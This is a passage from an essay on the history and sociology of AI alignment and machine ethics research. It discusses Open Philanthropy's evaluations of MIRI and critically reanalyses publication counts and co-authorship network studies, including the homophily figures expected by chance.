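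He based the forecasts partly on reviews from IJCAI, which he had passed on to Open Philanthropy. He expected most reviewers to say, as before, that the mathematics was correct but they didn't quite understand the problem or see any applications. He doesn't say whether IJCAI accepted the work. The reviews show that by 2016 MIRI was submitting some of its theoretical research to large conferences, so it was no longer simply choosing to stay away.

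MIRI's staff also objected to Open Philanthropy's choice of papers. They had sent it "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, on how agents can reason about other agents that are reasoning about them. The staff said it was the only paper they had sent that they had written with academic publication and outreach in mind. UAI accepted it in 2016, and Soares put its chance of a good external report at 40% or more. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the other criteria for the review, which included a preference for work by newer staff. The reviewers therefore assessed MIRI's everyday research and not its best attempt to interest academics. That was reasonable for a funder, but it makes the review a poor guide to how MIRI's papers would have fared if the staff had written them all for journals.

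The confidential result at least partly changed Open Philanthropy's mind. "Logical Induction", which MIRI released in September 2016, treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. The prices count as reasonable if no trader using a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. With this one test, MIRI's researchers could get both abilities they had struggled to combine.

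In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of "Logical Induction" by a machine learning researcher whom peers considered outstanding and who was also interested in AI safety. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. By 2017 it had also made more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

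## What publication counts and co-authorship studies show

Several research teams have counted papers on AI safety or mapped co-authorship. These studies cover thousands of researchers, so they depend much less on a few well-documented cases such as Hibbard's rejection. But the co-authorship studies compare AI safety with AI ethics rather than machine ethics, and mostly cover the years after 2020. The publication counts that go back further either combine machine ethics and alignment or leave one of them out.

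### Alignment papers from 2016 to 2020

In 2020 Riedel and Deibel released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. They mainly wanted to help donors compare organisations by their research, and also hoped others would build on it. The database contained about 360 traditionally formatted items, such as articles, books and reports, published from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations that included MIRI, FHI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI. They tried to find nearly all such items from these organisations. They also included about 570 other items, such as earlier research, blog posts and papers from other organisations, but covered these less fully.

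They also divided each organisation's output by type and found that the mix varied. Some types, such as journal articles and conference papers, had passed peer review, while "manuscripts" had not, or not yet. They described manuscripts as the only type without peer or editorial review, but defined a white paper as one that an institution endorses without outside peer review. They were therefore counting an institution's approval of its own report as editorial review.

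Their main analysis leaves out blog and forum posts because their coverage of these was too haphazard to analyse. That was sensible for comparing organisations, but nobody can use the mix of types to estimate how much alignment research went through peer review, because the 360 items include only work in formats intended for formal review. Excluding other formats makes alignment look more like an ordinary academic field than it was.

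The database gives only a rough idea of how much is missing. It has 92 traditionally formatted technical papers from all organisations for 2019 and 82 for 2020. Riedel and Deibel say that including web content would turn this fall into a rise, from 125 to 161, but it isn't clear whether these figures count web items alone or papers and web items together. Web items would be about a quarter of the technical research in 2019 if the figures are totals, and more than half if they are not. Even the higher share would be an undercount, since the database included only posts that had become well known among alignment researchers. But a typical post contains less research than a typical paper.

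This treatment undercounts some organisations more than others. AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, published much of its research on a blog and a wiki, so Riedel and Deibel counted only its featured articles. MIRI had stopped publishing most of its work. Apart from blog posts, its only 2020 entries in the database were papers that were already several years old. One was "Cheating Death in Damascus", Levinstein and Soares's paper on functional decision theory. It had been available since at least 2017, but the database lists it under 2020 because it dates published articles by their formal publication.

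A reader of Riedel and Deibel's post pointed out another bias, towards researchers at the listed organisations. The database included an image recognition paper by Dan Hendrycks that had co-authors at DeepMind, but not another from the same year that had no such co-authors and four times as many citations. Riedel replied that both papers were borderline and added the missing one. He said the only efficient ways they had found to collect papers were asking organisations for lists and reading review articles. They could therefore easily miss researchers outside the listed organisations, just as an academic bibliography might omit researchers without a university post.

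Riedel and Deibel's database contains almost no machine ethics because they excluded any paper that would probably have been written without concerns about transformative AI. That rule would exclude the Andersons' program for dealing with patients who refuse treatment, and nearly everything from the 2005 symposium. Full coverage also begins only in 2016, partly because organisations often lacked complete records of older work, so the database does not fully cover the years when alignment researchers relied most on their own websites.

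### Older literature in the counts

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, covered a more useful period, 1985 to 2019. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers on topics such as fairness, explainable AI and value alignment. They adjusted each search until about 90% of a sample of its results were relevant. The number of papers on AI ethics grew steadily from 2003 and much faster from 2010.

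Their search for AI ethics included papers containing "machine ethics" or "friendly AI", as well as papers that mentioned both superintelligence and risk. Articles by the Andersons and by Bostrom could therefore count toward the same total, and the growth might have come from either field or from other work on the ethics of AI. Value alignment had its own search, but it only included papers containing the word "ethics", so it would miss a purely mathematical paper on alignment that never used the word.

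Juric and colleagues found that *AI and Society* and *Ethics and Information Technology* had each published 32 of these AI ethics papers, and *Minds and Machines* had published 16. All three were on the list of journals that Muehlhauser gave SIAI in 2011, so he had identified suitable journals. The numbers don't show how many of the papers came from alignment researchers. Juric and colleagues also noted that a lot of interesting work appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments. They thought this made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented.

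Each field's literature reviews show more directly what its researchers considered relevant. Tolmeijer et al. (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched eight academic databases for the word "implementation" plus any of seven names for the field, including "artificial morality" and "robot ethics". The databases returned about 700 results, some presumably duplicates, and only four came from AAAI's publications. The review included 49 papers, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024).

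Tolmeijer and colleagues left "Friendly AI" out of the search terms because it described theoretical approaches to machine ethics. This was a fair reason in a review of working systems, and it means they saw Friendly AI as part of their own subject, as Muehlhauser had. But they credited the term to "Yampolsky", apparently meaning Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote the 2013 *Topoi* article with Joshua Fox. Yudkowsky had already used it in the title of a web document in 2001. The mistake suggests that machine ethicists knew Friendly AI from academic publications rather than from the web documents behind them.

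On the alignment side, *AI risk bibliography (draft)* follows the opposite rule. It begins with an 1863 newspaper piece by the novelist Samuel Butler, but omits most machine ethics articles, including only those that discuss machine ethics in the context of AI as an existential risk. The compiler knew of the other articles and judged that they were about a different subject. Each field's bibliography therefore directed readers away from the other field, and journal editors and referees had no part in either choice. These are only two examples, but a difference in subject matter explains both choices better than peer review does.

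### How one study sorted papers into safety and ethics

The largest study of co-authorship is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four were general AI and machine learning conferences, including NeurIPS and AAAI; five were on language processing; and three specialised in ethics, fairness or security.

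They selected and labelled the papers in several steps:

1. They wrote a list of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, taken mostly from surveys of each field.
2. They kept the 11,831 papers whose text matched at least one keyword.
3. A language model read the titles and abstracts and removed papers that were not mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
4. They divided the number of safety keywords in each paper by the total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 made it a pure safety paper and a score of 0 a pure ethics paper. Anything in between was mixed.

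The third step was necessary because the keywords alone let in many irrelevant papers. In a test, they wrongly matched 41% of unrelated papers as safety and 56% as ethics. The language model agreed with human checkers on more than 90% of decisions about which papers to keep. But the final labels still came from keyword counts, and some keywords are very broad. "Testing" and "interpretability" count as safety, for example, while "transparency" and "copyright" count as ethics.

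"Machine ethics" is one of the ethics keywords. A paper on the formal verification of machine ethics would be classified as mixed, because "formal verification" is a safety keyword. The data therefore include machine ethicists, mostly on the ethics side, but they are too few and too scattered to identify as a group. The study also leaves out philosophy journals and robotics conferences, where machine ethicists published much of their work.

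About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% were pure ethics and only 9.5% were mixed. But of the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection, 51% were mixed, meaning they had used both vocabularies. That doesn't fit easily with the idea of two isolated communities, although broad keywords make it easy for an author to qualify as mixed.

### How much separation chance would produce

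Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group. They call this homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself. The figure means little without knowing what percentage to expect by chance.

Imagine a conference where 70% of the authors work on safety and 30% on ethics, and a computer pairs them at random. The chance that both members of a pair work on safety is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The chance that both work on ethics is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. So 58% of the pairs would be in the same group even though nobody had any preference. For two groups with shares p and q, the general formula is:

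Same-group pairs expected by chance = p² + q²

The result is lowest, at 50%, when the groups are equal in size. It rises to 82% when one group has 90% of the authors.

The study's figures can be used to estimate what share of collaborations would fall within one group if authors paired at random. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% with other ethics researchers. Together with the overall 83.1%, these percentages fit a network of just two groups, in which about 47% of collaborations are between two safety authors, 36% are between two ethics authors and 17% cross between the groups. Safety authors then fill about 55% of the places in these collaborations, so random pairing would put 0.55² + 0.45², or roughly 51%, of collaborations within a group. The observed 83.1% is about 32 percentage points higher.

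Roytburg and Miller made a more sophisticated comparison of the same kind by shuffling the labels among the authors 1,000 times and, separately, rewiring the links at random. They say that the real network was more divided than chance could plausibly explain, but they don't give the average homophily of the shuffled networks. The 83.1% in their "baseline" row describes the full network before they removed anybody, not what chance would produce.

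The excess over chance is large, but some of it comes from the method. Authors get their labels from the papers they write, including joint papers. If two people's only papers are two joint papers on bias in hiring, both automatically get an ethics label. Shuffling the labels breaks this connection, so even if researchers had no preference for their own field, the real network would look more divided than the shuffled ones.

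A bigger problem is that the strict labels make it impossible for a pure safety author and a pure ethics author to have written a paper together, since its keywords would have to be only safety terms and also only ethics terms. Collaborations between the groups must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the calculation apparently assigned to one side or the other. Roytburg and Miller's description of the 83.1% as collaboration between people "exclusively focused" on one field therefore can't be quite right. The safest conclusion is that people who mostly used safety terms wrote mainly with one another, as did people who mostly used ethics terms.

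Group size would matter even more in a study of machine ethics, which *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* describes as not a very large area of research. If such a study had nine alignment researchers for every machine ethicist, 82% of random pairs would be in the same group, so a result of 83% might seem high but would be evidence of almost no separation.

### The authors who link safety and ethics

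Roytburg and Miller also looked at who connects the two groups. For every pair of one safety author and one ethics author, they found the shortest chain of co-authors linking the two and checked who was on it. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1% of these chains. The study's abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the detailed results rank authors.

A few prolific researchers account for most of the connections in almost any co-authorship network, so this is weak evidence that the link between the groups is unusually fragile. The study's random comparisons show that little of the effect is specific to safety and ethics.

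| Network | Chains through the top 1% of authors | Chains through the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Same links, with labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Links rewired, each author keeping the same number | 38.3% | 77.0% |

If the labels were assigned at random, the top 5% would still account for 86.4% of the chains. The observed share differs from this by 1.7 points, which is statistically significant but very small. The well-known figure of more than 85% therefore mainly reflects how AI researchers collaborate, and is little evidence about safety and ethics.

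Removing the best-connected people made the groups more separate. Homophily rose from 83.1% to 85.8% without the top 100 authors, and to 90.7% without the top 400, who were about 9% of the network. These prolific authors were evidently more likely than others to collaborate across groups. The study emphasizes more that the share of chains through the top 1% fell to zero after 100 authors were removed, but it also fell to zero in both kinds of random network.

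The distances between authors also show a smaller divide than talk of a schism suggests. A chain of at most five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so ethics authors were less often connected this closely to each other than to safety authors. At seven steps, the difference between within-group and cross-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

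Researchers who move between institutions seem to play a similar linking role within AI safety. *What holds AI safety together?* examines 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors. More than 95% of these authors belonged to a single connected network. People who had worked at more than one institution were heavily over-represented among those who linked other authors. Universities were the most central institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers but collaborated less with outsiders.

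The social scientists who made this map chose the papers by hand, partly from LessWrong and reading lists by well-known safety researchers, so it shows the field as its members see it. Readers objected that 200 papers were too few. One suggested that universities might look central partly because non-profit fellowship programmes use mentors from other institutions. The map's makers agreed this was possible and added that fellows might list their graduate programmes as their affiliation. The map contains no comparison with either kind of ethics research. Still, it includes some of the years after 2015, when alignment researchers were moving into universities and companies, and it is consistent with Armstrong, Orseau and others writing across institutions.

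### A comparison by topic

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the topics of ethics and safety papers but did not examine co-authorship. Their 1,770 ethics papers were the complete proceedings since 2018 of AIES and FAccT, the two largest conferences on AI ethics. Their 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They classified each paper as ethics or safety by its source, even if it mentioned both bias and existential risk.

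Their results partly agree with those of Roytburg and Miller. Ethics papers were far more likely to discuss racial disparity, injustice and the involvement of affected people in design. Methods for involving them were almost absent from the safety papers, which were more likely to discuss catastrophic risks, attacks on models and the inner workings of neural networks.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found considerable overlap between the two fields. One of them read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers and assigned each up to three topics, once from its own field's list and once from a combined list. Both fields worked on explaining AI decisions, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. They found the overlap most striking in methods for learning human values and preferences. Ethics researchers had developed ways to elicit people's different values and encode them in AI systems, while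 safety researchers had inferred goals from human behaviour or trained systems on human feedback. Bottom-up machine ethics and alignment also overlap in this area.

The two fields' papers also seemed to be growing more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to convert each paper's title and abstract into numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar any two papers were. Average similarity increased over the years, mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. They warn that the recent increase may partly reflect AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform.

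Researchers in the two fields can study increasingly similar topics but present their work at different conferences and write few papers together. Roytburg and Miller argue that the barriers are now more social and institutional than intellectual, and the overlap in topics supports this view to some extent. But their study measured only collaboration, and neither study looked at whether people in one field had read the other's work.

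Like the other counts, the comparison excludes blog posts, here because they usually lack the standard information the analysis needed. Leaving them out may make safety research look more like academic ethics than it would with LessWrong included. The comparison counts machine ethics papers at AIES as AI ethics and omits earlier ones.

### The gap before 2020

None of the network studies can show when machine ethics and alignment separated. Roytburg and Miller's data start in 2020, and the ethics papers in the 2026 comparison start in 2018. By then, thousands of machine learning researchers had entered both safety and ethics, and few of them had any connection with the Arlington symposium or SIAI.

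The disagreements were different too. Roytburg and Miller trace the recent divide partly to the complaint that worrying about existential risk takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Some safety researchers complain in turn that ethicists' demands for justice are too vague to build into a system. Neither complaint fits the earlier period well. A machine ethicist in 2006 was more likely to ignore SIAI than to accuse it of distracting the public. The Andersons had not made racial bias or surveillance their main subject, and they had written their ethical principles as working code.

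Training, standing and peer review could each explain why researchers had few co-authors in the other field, and these studies cannot show which of them did. Roytburg and Miller used only conference proceedings and excluded preprints, partly because preprints have not been through peer review. Their data therefore cannot show whether people collaborated more freely outside the review process.

Citations in the main books and articles from before 2015 would be better evidence. Roytburg and Miller avoided citation data because it is hard to interpret, and the team that mapped 200 papers made the same choice. But researchers in the two fields rarely wrote together, so even a dismissive citation would show that someone in one field had noticed the other.

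The names mentioned in a text can be revealing in the same way. In their 2006 article introducing machine ethics, Allen and colleagues illustrated the belief that AI would eventually become sentient by naming the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, both famous for popular books about the future. The passage does not mention Bostrom, although two of the three authors, Smit and Wallach, had helped edit the volume containing his paperclip paper.
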